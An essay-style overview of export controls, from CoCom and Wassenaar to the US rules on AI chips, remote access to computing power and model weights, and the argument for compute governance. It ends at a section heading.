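# Export controls from CoCom and Wassenaar to AI chips and compute governance

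## How states control strategic exports, from CoCom to the present US rules

Export controls are laws that require government permission to transfer certain goods, software or know-how to certain places or users, or for certain uses. Governments apply them to weapons and to dual-use items, such as machine tools, lasers and computers, which have both civilian and military uses. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used them to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc and China. Since October 2022, the United States has used them to limit China's access to the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, and to the machines that make those chips. Most of the legal tools are decades old, and much of the dispute over the new controls is about what the old ones achieved.

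### How a control works

Most controls begin with a list. Control by item applies to anything that meets a technical description, such as a chip above a stated speed. Whether the exporter of a listed item needs permission, called a licence, usually depends on the destination. Under this control by destination, the same machine may need a licence for China but not for Canada. Control by user depends on the recipient, so even ordinary goods may need a licence if a government has blacklisted the company receiving them. Control by use depends on the purpose, so an unlisted pump needs a licence once the exporter knows that a missile programme will use it. Such rules are called catch-all clauses because they cover unlisted goods.

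Exporters can still sell goods that require a licence if officials approve the sale. How often they approve depends on the review policy, the standard they apply to applications. They may weigh each sale on its merits, which is called case-by-case review, or apply a presumption of denial, which means they normally refuse. A government can therefore make a control much tighter or looser without changing its control list.

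US law also treats some transfers inside the United States as exports. A company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there makes a "deemed export" to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residence. A Californian chipmaker that shows a controlled production process to one of its own Chinese engineers may need the same licence as it would to send the documents to Shanghai. The rule does not apply to US permanent residents. It covers know-how and code, so letting the engineer operate a controlled machine is not by itself a deemed export.

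### CoCom, 1949 to 1994

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, brought together the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) describes it as an informal "gentlemen's agreement". It never became a treaty because several governments wanted to play down their trade discrimination against the Soviet bloc. Delegates met in Paris to negotiate lists of forbidden technologies, which each government then enforced through its own law. Decisions had to be unanimous, so any member could block a new entry on the lists or another member's request to sell a listed item as an exception.

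CoCom began to control computers in 1958. In *Computers for China*, Gong (2025) uses archives in several countries to trace the resulting disputes. In October 1968 the Japanese foreign ministry told Washington that it would not accept stricter computer controls toward China. The US delegation answered that no computer on CoCom's list should go to China, since computers could improve the yield of nuclear warheads and the accuracy of missiles. A month later Britain proposed freeing computers for civilian work such as geological surveys and censuses, and the Americans objected again. At the time China faced tighter rules than the Soviet Union on 42 items, a gap that officials called the "China differential". The American position softened after President Nixon's opening to Beijing, and by March 1975 the members had removed 41 of the 42 items from the differential. Only computers remained, though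 members could still approve one-off sales for civilian purposes. Gong concludes that CoCom, though meant to restrict trade, also became the place where its members negotiated their way into the Chinese market.

Unlike its partners, the United States claimed authority over re-exports, meaning shipments from one foreign country to another of goods with American content or know-how. When the Scottish firm John Brown Engineering wanted to sell gas turbines to China in 1971, the British government sought a US licence because the turbines used General Electric's designs and components. The US government agreed quickly. But in 1982 the Reagan administration forbade foreign firms to supply American-designed equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The British government ordered John Brown to honour its contract anyway, and the administration cut the firm off from US exports until dropping the policy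 that November.

The most damaging breach of CoCom's rules came from companies in member states. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could shape large ship propellers. The Norwegian state-owned arms maker Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk supplied the electronic controls. CoCom's rules forbade the sale, so Toshiba Machine told Japanese officials that the machines were a simpler model. The machines went to a Leningrad shipyard, and when the affair became public in 1987, American officials blamed them for a new generation of quiet Soviet submarines. The officials probably overstated the machines' role, because the Soviet navy had begun to build quieter boats before the machines arrived, and John Walker, an American spying for Moscow, had revealed how easily the US Navy could hear the older ones.

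According to Lind and Mastanduno, Toshiba had earlier turned the Soviet buyers down, but changed its mind when it learned that French firms were selling them similar equipment. The French government defended those sales by saying the machines were only "slightly above" CoCom's limits. If one firm obeys the controls and a competitor sells anyway, the first firm loses the order and the buyer still gets the machine. CoCom had no penalties of its own for such sales. Japan prosecuted Toshiba Machine, and in 1988 the US Congress barred imports from the company and from Kongsberg's trading arm for three years.

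### What CoCom achieved

Nobody has measured CoCom's effect well. Maurice Mountain, who directed export controls at the US Defense Department, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. Philip Hanson, an economist who studied Soviet purchases of Western technology, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. A later Defense Department calculation, which drew on documents from a Soviet defector, put the US lead in microelectronics at 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s and only 4 to 6 a decade later. The department blamed the decline on Soviet acquisition of Western technology.

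These figures conflict, since Mountain's two to five years falls in the same decade as the later study's 10 to 12. Both come from a department with a stake in the answer, because Mountain ran the controls and by the 1980s the department wanted stricter ones. Neither figure separates the effect of the controls from whatever else held the Soviet Union back.

The Soviet Union obtained much of the technology that CoCom denied it. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB officers worked on acquiring foreign technology, and the CIA's deputy director said in 1982 that intelligence operations had supplied about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. Soviet industry struggled to use it. Managers had little to gain from risking a new process, suppliers had few direct links with one another, and by the time engineers had copied a Western plant, Western technology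 had advanced. Hanson found that managers at one chemical plant made the British exporters rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three turns counterclockwise. Lind and Mastanduno think this inability to absorb technology was perhaps the most important cause of the Soviet lag. If they are right, most of the gap would have opened without CoCom.

They draw three lessons from this history for the controls on China. First, controls that start narrow tend to widen, because civilian technology contributes to military power, foreign crises lead to new restrictions, and politicians gain by accusing one another of softness. Wider controls are harder to enforce and give suppliers more reason to defect. Second, the target country finds ways around the controls, and China is better placed to do this than the Soviet Union was, since its firms can absorb and improve what they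 obtain. Third, controls divide allies. This happened in CoCom even though its members shared a fear of the Soviet Union, whereas today's allies see China as a more distant threat and a more valuable customer.

A defender of the present controls can accept nearly all of the history and still reject the conclusion. Lind and Mastanduno consider it a failure that the Soviet Union remained a dangerous military rival for four decades, but concede that well-coordinated controls plausibly slowed it down, and a delay may be all that a government wants. They also judge that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members had settled on a short list. The defender can add that Toshiba had French competitors, while the most advanced chipmaking machines come from a handful of firms, in one case from a single firm. The point about absorption can also support controls, because although denying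 a machine achieves little if the country could not have used it properly, it achieves more if the country would have learned from it, provided the denial holds.

This reply is persuasive on delay and the choice of targets, but much less so on the lesson about allies. If a few foreign firms make the indispensable machines, their governments bear much of the burden of any embargo, and it fails without those governments' cooperation.

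### Wassenaar and the European Union

CoCom disbanded in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, dates from 1996 and is named after the Dutch town that hosted the founding meeting. It has 42 participating states, including Russia but not China. It maintains a common control list but names no target country and does not oblige participants to refuse any sale. Each participant makes its own licensing decisions and exchanges information with the others. The United States can no longer veto a French sale, for example, as it could at CoCom in Paris.

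Changes to the list still need consensus, which gives Russia a veto. Lind and Mastanduno report that as relations with the West worsened, Russia obstructed updates and used the exchange of information to gather intelligence. The list therefore fell behind in the technologies that mattered most to the dispute with China.

The European Union supplements the Wassenaar Arrangement with a binding law, the Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 (Regulation 2021/821). Its common list, Annex I, draws on Wassenaar and similar bodies, and exporters need a licence to send a listed item outside the EU. National authorities, not the European Commission, decide on licence applications. Catch-all clauses extend the licence requirement to unlisted items that may be used for weapons of mass destruction, for military purposes in a country under an arms embargo or, in the case of surveillance technology, for repression.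 Article 9 lets a member state control further items for reasons of public security, and Article 10 lets other member states require licences based on that state's list.

Member states used these two articles to get around the deadlock at Wassenaar. The Netherlands used national powers to control chipmaking equipment in 2023, and Spain and France drew up national lists that included quantum computers. As a result, the same export could need a licence in one member state but not in another. In September 2025 the Commission added items to Annex I that Wassenaar members had failed to agree on, including advanced computing chips, equipment for making and testing chips, and quantum computers. The additions took effect that November and gave the EU a single list again. Each member state still makes its own licensing decisions, so the Netherlands could refuse an export that Italy would allow.

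### The US rules

American controls reach much further beyond the country's borders. They rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the president broad authority with no expiry date. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, administers the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS keeps a list of controlled items and a chart of the destinations for which each needs a licence. It also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign companies, institutes and individuals to whom exports need a licence, often even for items that would otherwise need none. It can also bind a single company through a private "is-informed" letter, without publishing a general rule.

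The EAR apply to goods in the United States and to American goods anywhere in the world. They also apply to foreign-made goods on two separate grounds, which commentators often confuse. First, a foreign product falls under the EAR if controlled American parts or software make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25 percent but zero for some chipmaking machines. Second, under the foreign direct product rule, which dates from 1959, a product with no American parts can fall under the EAR because it was made with American technology or software, or by a plant whose main equipment derives from them.

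Suppose a company in Shenzhen designs a chip and a foundry, or contract manufacturer, in Taiwan makes it. The chip has never been in the United States and contains nothing American, so the EAR do not cover it on the basis of origin or content. But the foundry uses etching and deposition machines from American suppliers, so the chip may count as a direct product of American technology. Whether it needs a licence then depends on who will receive it and what it can do. If the customer is Huawei, the Chinese telecoms group, which is marked for special treatment on the Entity List, the foundry needs a BIS licence even for a modest chip. If the customer is on no list, a chip going to China needs a licence if its performance is above the thresholds that BIS has set since October 2022, which a simple washing machine controller would not reach. Taiwan's own export law also applies.

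The foundry complies because it cannot run its plant without American machines, spare parts and software. BIS extended the rule to Huawei's chip designs in May 2020, and by September TSMC, Taiwan's largest foundry, had stopped supplying Huawei.

### Dutch and Japanese controls, and the MATCH Act

Chip factories need some machines that American firms do not make. The Dutch company ASML leads in lithography, the step that prints circuit patterns on silicon with light. Its most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. An older generation uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and the better versions, called immersion machines, have a film of water between the lens and the wafer. Tokyo Electron and other Japanese firms are strong in neighbouring steps. After the United States restricted its own toolmakers in October 2022, it needed the Dutch and Japanese governments to do the same,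 because Chinese factories could otherwise have bought from firms in those countries.

The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding on chipmaking equipment in January 2023 but never published its text. That July, Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment. The Netherlands did the same for ASML's more capable immersion machines in September. A year later, it took over the licensing of two older immersion models that the United States had been controlling through its rule on American content. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*.

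The allied rules differ from the American ones in more than length. They list machines and leave officials to judge each application, and neither set names China as its target. The US rules add restrictions on particular Chinese factories, on components for Chinese toolmakers and on the help American citizens may give to advanced chip plants. When BIS widened the foreign direct product rule for chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands, whose own controls it was relying on. Maintenance remained contentious because machines already in China need regular servicing by their makers. According to Lind and Mastanduno, the Trump administration negotiated with both governments in 2025 to stop ASML and Tokyo Electron staff from servicing equipment at Chinese sites.

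A bill now before Congress would set a deadline for this bargaining. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, would give allied supplier countries 150 days to adopt controls with the same practical effect as the American ones, with one possible extension of 90 days. If an ally missed the deadline, the administration would have to claim jurisdiction over that country's equipment, restrict the essential American components inside it, or both. The bill as introduced covers equipment that no "country of concern" makes in high volume at comparable quality, plus every immersion DUV machine regardless of performance. It would also require a licence, with a policy of denial, for servicing at the Chinese plants it covers, including remote troubleshooting and software updates. Foreign-owned factories already operating in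 China would keep their access to equipment, and the act would expire after five years.

The bill places a foreign machine under US jurisdiction if it contains any controlled American content or a chip that American technology presumably helped to make, a test that nearly every modern machine would meet.

The MATCH Act's Senate sponsors say it aims to keep adversaries from buying "chokepoint" equipment that they cannot build themselves (Ricketts, *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act*, 2026). Defenders of export controls answer Lind and Mastanduno in the same way, by arguing that states should control only what the target cannot get elsewhere. Yet the bill covers all immersion machines, which fits Lind and Mastanduno's prediction that such lists grow, and the allied reaction fits their warning about partners. The Dutch foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between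 partners", Stanciuc reported in November. China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, and the company's finance chief argued that lost sales would only speed up Chinese toolmakers. According to wire reports relayed in Ma's *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that he was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill, and the government has raised the possibility of countermeasures. The Dutch parliament then wrote to Congress (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026), and on 4 December Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced his own appeal (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026).

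As of 5 December 2026, the MATCH Act is not law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April (AIP, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*, 2026). In July, Senate leaders planned to add it to the annual defence bill along with two bills on AI chips (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). That route matters because Congress passes a defence bill every year. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures only on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes his approval as the last the package needed and cites Bloomberg as saying that the final text was expected within days. The final terms for allies may differ from those in the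 April bill, and both chambers and the president still have to approve the package.

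## What the US controls cover: chips, rented computing and AI models

BIS published its first controls on advanced AI chips for China on 7 October 2022. The rules defined "advanced" using numerical thresholds that an exporter could check against a chip's data sheet. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, then built products that fell just below those thresholds, and BIS revised the thresholds. BIS later extended the controls to rented computing and, for a time, to AI models.

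### Chips

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence if it met two thresholds. The first was a computing-power score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of each operation. Multiplying by bit length puts different chips on one scale, because a chip can usually do twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) for exchanging data with other chips, which matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that must constantly share results. Nvidia's A100, then its standard AI chip, met both thresholds. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its link ran at exactly 600 GB/s.

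The same rule restricted equipment for Chinese factories that could make advanced processors or memory. For processors, the threshold was roughly the 14 to 16 nanometre generation of manufacturing.

The rule covered only chips that reached both thresholds, so Nvidia needed to lower only one figure. It cut the A100's link to 400 GB/s and sold the result in China as the A800, then did the same to the faster H100 and called it the H800. Both kept all the computing power that counted under the rule. The Chinese company DeepSeek later reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, so good engineers could work around the slower link.

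| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | Computing power (TPP) | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 |
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 1,800 | 8,000 |

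In October 2023 BIS dropped the limit on link speed and kept the measure of computing power, now called total processing performance (TPP). Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence, which ended sales of the A800 and H800. BIS also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without it, a designer could have split one powerful chip into several small ones, each below 4,800, and joined them again in a single package. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more therefore needed a licence if its density was at least 5.92. For weaker data-centre chips, exporters needed a licence or had to notify BIS in advance. This rule covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

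BIS also used the Entity List against Chinese chip designers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes how BIS listed two such firms and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. Foundries needed a licence to send them chips.

Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold. It uses the same piece of silicon as the H100, about 814 square millimetres, with much of the computing capacity switched off. Its density is therefore 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold. The H20 fell outside both parts of the lower band and needed no licence.

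The H20 was still a useful chip. A language model must repeatedly fetch its parameters from memory to generate text, so memory speed often limits how fast a trained model runs. The H20 has faster memory than the H100, and the 2023 rule did not restrict memory speed.

In December 2024, BIS imposed a licence requirement on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, if its bandwidth exceeded 2 GB/s per square millimetre. All HBM then in production exceeded that. The main target was Chinese chip designers, who bought HBM from abroad for their own processors. The package also covered 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and added 140 names to the Entity List. It did not restrict the H20, because memory already packaged with a processor counts as part of that chip.

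In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped exports of Nvidia's H20 chip on security grounds. It sent the company a letter requiring a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments. In July the company said that the government had promised to grant licences, and in August President Trump announced that the government would take 15 percent of the revenue from these sales. The published thresholds did not change during these four months.

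In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory. The H200's TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832, nearly seven times the H20's and more than three times the 2023 threshold. It still needs a licence, but a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026 replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s (BIS, 2026). These limits are just above the specifications of the MI325X, made by Nvidia's rival AMD, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. They exclude Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200.

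To qualify for the milder policy, the exporter must certify that supply in the United States is sufficient, that an independent American laboratory has tested the chips, and that the buyer screens its own customers, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the volume sold to American customers. Exporters must also identify remote users in listed countries of concern (Mayer Brown, 2026), a sign that BIS was already worried about rented computing. The policy applies only to exports from the United States. Most other applications stay under a presumption of denial, as Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains.

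The requirement to ship from American soil also helps the government collect its share, which it had raised to 25 percent. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, so they must enter the United States for testing before they can go to China. The day after BIS released the rule, Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on such imports, so the government is paid when the chips arrive, whatever the buyer later does with them.

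In late February 2026, Nvidia told investors that the US government had approved small quantities of H200s for Chinese customers, but that the company had not yet earned any revenue from them and did not know whether China would let the chips in.

### Which countries get the chips

Chinese users can obtain chips smuggled through other countries or use chips located there over the internet. In response, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published on 15 January 2025, limited chip exports worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. The first contained the United States and close allies such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan, which could buy almost freely. The third contained Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in BIS's classification), which include China, Russia and Iran. All other countries, including India, Israel and Poland, were in the second tier.

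Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the basic quota for each second-tier country as a combined TPP of 790 million, or about 50,000 high-end chips, which a country could double by making certain commitments to the US government. Even in the first tier, some buyers had to promise not to pass chips on to other countries. According to the summary on JD Supra, this promise also covered renting out access, and for orders above 253 million TPP the exporter had to give BIS the buyer's certification before shipping.

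Chip companies and several governments protested, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. That same month Trump toured the Gulf and made deals with individual governments. The United Arab Emirates planned a very large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, and a preliminary agreement reportedly allowed it 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, about ten times the entire basic quota under the rule. In return, the UAE promised to finance data centres at least as large in the United States. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each for G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one.

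The quotas set the same limits for every country in a tier, and countries knew those limits in advance. The deals let Washington ask each buyer for more, including investment and security promises. They also made access depend on a relationship with one administration, and a government that missed out had no published standard to appeal to.

Abandoning the Diffusion Rule also created doubt about older controls that its text had restated. One of them, in force since November 2023, covers foreign subsidiaries of companies based in China. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that this control still applied, whatever country the subsidiary operated in (Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026)). A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore could not buy an H200 without a licence, but it could rent one from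 a Malaysian company.

### Rented computing

Renting was legal because of how BIS had long defined an export. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, and repeated this in 2014. The customer receives the results of a calculation, and the machine stays where it is. The position attracted little attention until a single rented data centre could train a powerful AI model. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS direct authority over such rentals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) notes that Congress was taking up remote access in the same month that licensing reopened a path for H200 sales.

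BIS acted first, with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It does not declare renting to be an export. Instead it controls the chips inside the data centre. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another D:5 country or Macau. Officials review applications case by case. (The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI throughout, following an executive order.)

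"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 758 H200s at 15,832 TPP each, or 334 B200s. DeepSeek's V3 cluster, at about 32 million TPP, would have been well over the limit. A cluster just under the limit could still have repeated the V3 training run in about five months, based on the 2.8 million chip-hours DeepSeek reported. The same cluster would need more than ten years for a run of 10^26 operations, the scale at which the Diffusion Rule began to control models, assuming the chips worked at 40 percent of their peak speed. The threshold therefore prevents unlicensed frontier training but still allows smaller models to be trained.

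Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes several provisions meant to prevent evasion. An operator must add up the computing power of "linked data centres", meaning sites that share work over a network. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later takes on a large Chinese tenant, the change of use also needs a licence, even if the present owner was not involved in the original export. Foreign-made servers containing American chips are covered as well, because the usual exemption for small amounts of American content does not apply.

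Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows its users, are exempt because BIS reasons that they do not pose the same security threat.

The rule also formally repeals the Diffusion Rule but brings back some of its country-based licensing. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Shipments to companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports (Stan 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). An American cloud company in Johor can therefore keep receiving chips while a Malaysian competitor waits for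 a licence, though both need a licence to serve large Chinese tenants. The rule sets no quotas, but the Commerce Department has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower standing under US export controls.

Foundries must also presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. Under the November rule, they have fewer ways to show this when the designer or its parent company is in a country to which AI chip exports require a licence.

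Industry lawyers have objected most to what the rule implies about past deployments for Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's statements about their legal status "contestable". Operators had relied on advice that BIS gave in 2009 and later reaffirmed, and they could face penalties if the government now treats those deployments as violations. The firm also expects disputes over the threshold and over which sites count as linked, and suggests that operators consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest. Comments are open until 19 January 2027.

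The way the government drafted the rule has also caused unease. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the text was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that they had never seen this before. As a result, BIS must now interpret and enforce technical definitions that other departments wrote.

The largest remaining gap is inside the United States. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies may still build data centres there and use them from abroad. The November rule controls exports and later transfers between or within foreign countries, so it does not cover chips that stay in the United States. The Remote Access Security Act could close this gap, but Nanos and colleagues still listed it among coming legislation on 4 December. The recommender exemption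 is a smaller weakness. The same chips can switch from ranking videos to training a language model within a day, so the exemption's value as a safeguard depends on whether the operator can see what its tenant is running.

### AI models

A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that the developer adjusts during training. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model on their own machines. The Diffusion Rule was the first to put weights on the US control list, under entry 4E091. It required a licence to export the weights of a "closed" model, one whose developer keeps them private, if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. A company might export weights to serve foreign customers from a data centre near them. Open-weight models, whose weights are published, were exempt, and so were closed models less capable than the best open ones.

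BIS never enforced this control, and the November rule deleted it. Its removal may weaken security only modestly, because developers of closed models have strong commercial reasons to guard their weights, and a licence requirement would not stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing them. The control might have done more by making security a condition of placing weights in foreign data centres.

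By then the government had already found another way to restrict a model. On 12 June 2026, while 4E091 was still in the regulations but unenforced, BIS sent an is-informed letter to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Anthropic responded by shutting the model down worldwide. It then released the model in part, and in full by 30 June.

Critics questioned the legal basis, and BIS's own past advice helps their case. According to the Wiley alert, BIS had long held that no export takes place when foreigners use software on an American server without downloading it or receiving its code. A person who asks Claude a question receives an answer, not the model's weights. Recipients of such letters also have few remedies. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from most of the ordinary law on public comment and judicial review of agency decisions, so a company that doubts a letter's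 legality will usually comply first and negotiate afterwards. The government's best defence is that a published rule takes months, while a dangerous capability may need a response within days. That justifies a temporary order better than an unpublished standard. The November repeal removed the published control on weights but not the power to send letters.

Neither the letter nor the repealed rule settled what to do about open-weight models. One argument for controlling them is that if the United States denies China computing power because of the models China could train, it makes little sense to let American companies publish such models. Another is that publication is irreversible. A developer can withdraw a hosted model or block an abusive customer, but it cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied, and those people can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

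Opponents reply that a licence for particular destinations cannot work for something published to everyone at once, so any effective control would amount to a ban on publication. Such a ban would meet constitutional objections. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, though weights are a harder case because people cannot read them as they read code. A ban would also lead foreign users to turn to the weights that DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies publish. And a downloaded model needs chips to run, so hardware controls still limit how widely a Chinese user can deploy it. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another Commerce Department agency, advised against restricting open weights for the time being and recommended that the government monitor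 the risks.

The case for controlling American open-weight models depends largely on how far the best of them is ahead of its best foreign rival. If the gap is small, a control denies China almost nothing, just as blocking Toshiba's machines would have achieved little while French firms sold similar ones. The case would be much stronger if an American company proposed to publish a model that was far ahead of any other and could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons development. But the danger would then come from every user, Americans included, and export law does not apply to an American who downloads the file in the United States.

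## The argument for governing AI through computing power

A government cannot easily stop a foreign company from reading a research paper or copying published code, but it can count chips and block their export. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for basing AI policy on this difference. Its 19 authors, who worked at OpenAI, universities and research institutes, argue that governments can steer AI development by monitoring, allocating or restricting computing power, or "compute". This approach is called compute governance.

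The argument has four steps. First, the most capable models, known as frontier models, need a great deal of compute. Second, governments can control compute better than the other ingredients of AI. Third, a threshold number of computing operations can identify the models that deserve scrutiny. Fourth, rules can still apply to a chip after it is sold. Defending the controls on China as a safety measure requires a further claim that Sastry and colleagues do not make, that denying compute to a rival makes AI safer. They prescribe no policy, and they disagreed among themselves about which of their proposals were desirable.

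### Frontier models need a great deal of compute

Sastry and colleagues report that the compute behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010 and grew 350 million-fold in 13 years. Compute per dollar doubled only about every two years, so developers were also spending far more. They did so because the returns were predictable. Experiments have found "scaling laws" under which each tenfold increase in compute cuts a model's error on its training task by roughly the same proportion. Particular skills, such as arithmetic, are harder to forecast.

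Yet small models keep catching up with large ones. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, points out that Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed the Emirati model Falcon, with 180 billion. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by text, and Meta trained Llama on more than four times as much text. Llama therefore took about a fifth of Falcon's compute, although it had only about a twentieth of the parameters. Still, Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year.

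*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) expresses a model's performance as p = f_a(f_h(i)), where i is the money a developer spends on compute, f_h converts money into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Better hardware improves f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. Either improvement has an access effect, meaning that more developers can afford a given level of performance, and a performance effect, meaning that every developer gets more performance from the same budget. The biggest spenders therefore stay ahead and reach new capabilities first, unless performance hits a ceiling.

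On this view, a shortage of compute delays a follower by a period that depends on how quickly algorithms improve. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute but learns of new algorithms at the same time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the follower reaches the leader's present level in about two years. If it falls sixtyfold, the follower takes about seven months. The leader will have advanced further by then, but the range shows how uncertain the delay from a chip embargo is.

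Whether a delay helps depends on which danger a government fears. If it fears a rival's superior model, it needs to keep its lead, which the performance effect preserves. If it fears a model that can design a pathogen, it cares about when anyone can train one, and the access effect brings that date closer each year. Sastry and colleagues accept this, and suggest using the most capable models to build defences in the meantime.

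A follower can also save compute by distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one, and chip controls do little to prevent this. Anthropic attributes the near-parity of Chinese models to talent, loopholes in the export controls and large-scale distillation of American models. The company sells such models and wants tighter controls, so it has a stake in this explanation. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it is better suited to catching up than to overtaking.

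Another objection concerns inference, which means running a trained model. Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a modest model may match a much larger one if its user lets it compute for longer on each problem. Compute remains just as important because inference also needs chips, but some of it moves from training, where a regulator can watch one large event, to everyday use.

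Heim has since changed the emphasis of his case. In a commentary for RAND, *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), he predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, because even a country short of chips can gather enough for one good training run. In December 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind. He argued that the controls affect the whole ecosystem more than any single model, by limiting how many companies can work at the frontier and how widely they can deploy their models. He put the American advantage in total compute at roughly ten to one, although the accompanying chart implies a little over six to one.

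This version is easier to defend than the claim that the controls will keep China from building frontier models. But it is a weaker argument for safety, because a single dangerous model may be enough to cause a catastrophe, and Heim concedes that China can probably train one.

### Governments can control compute better than data or code

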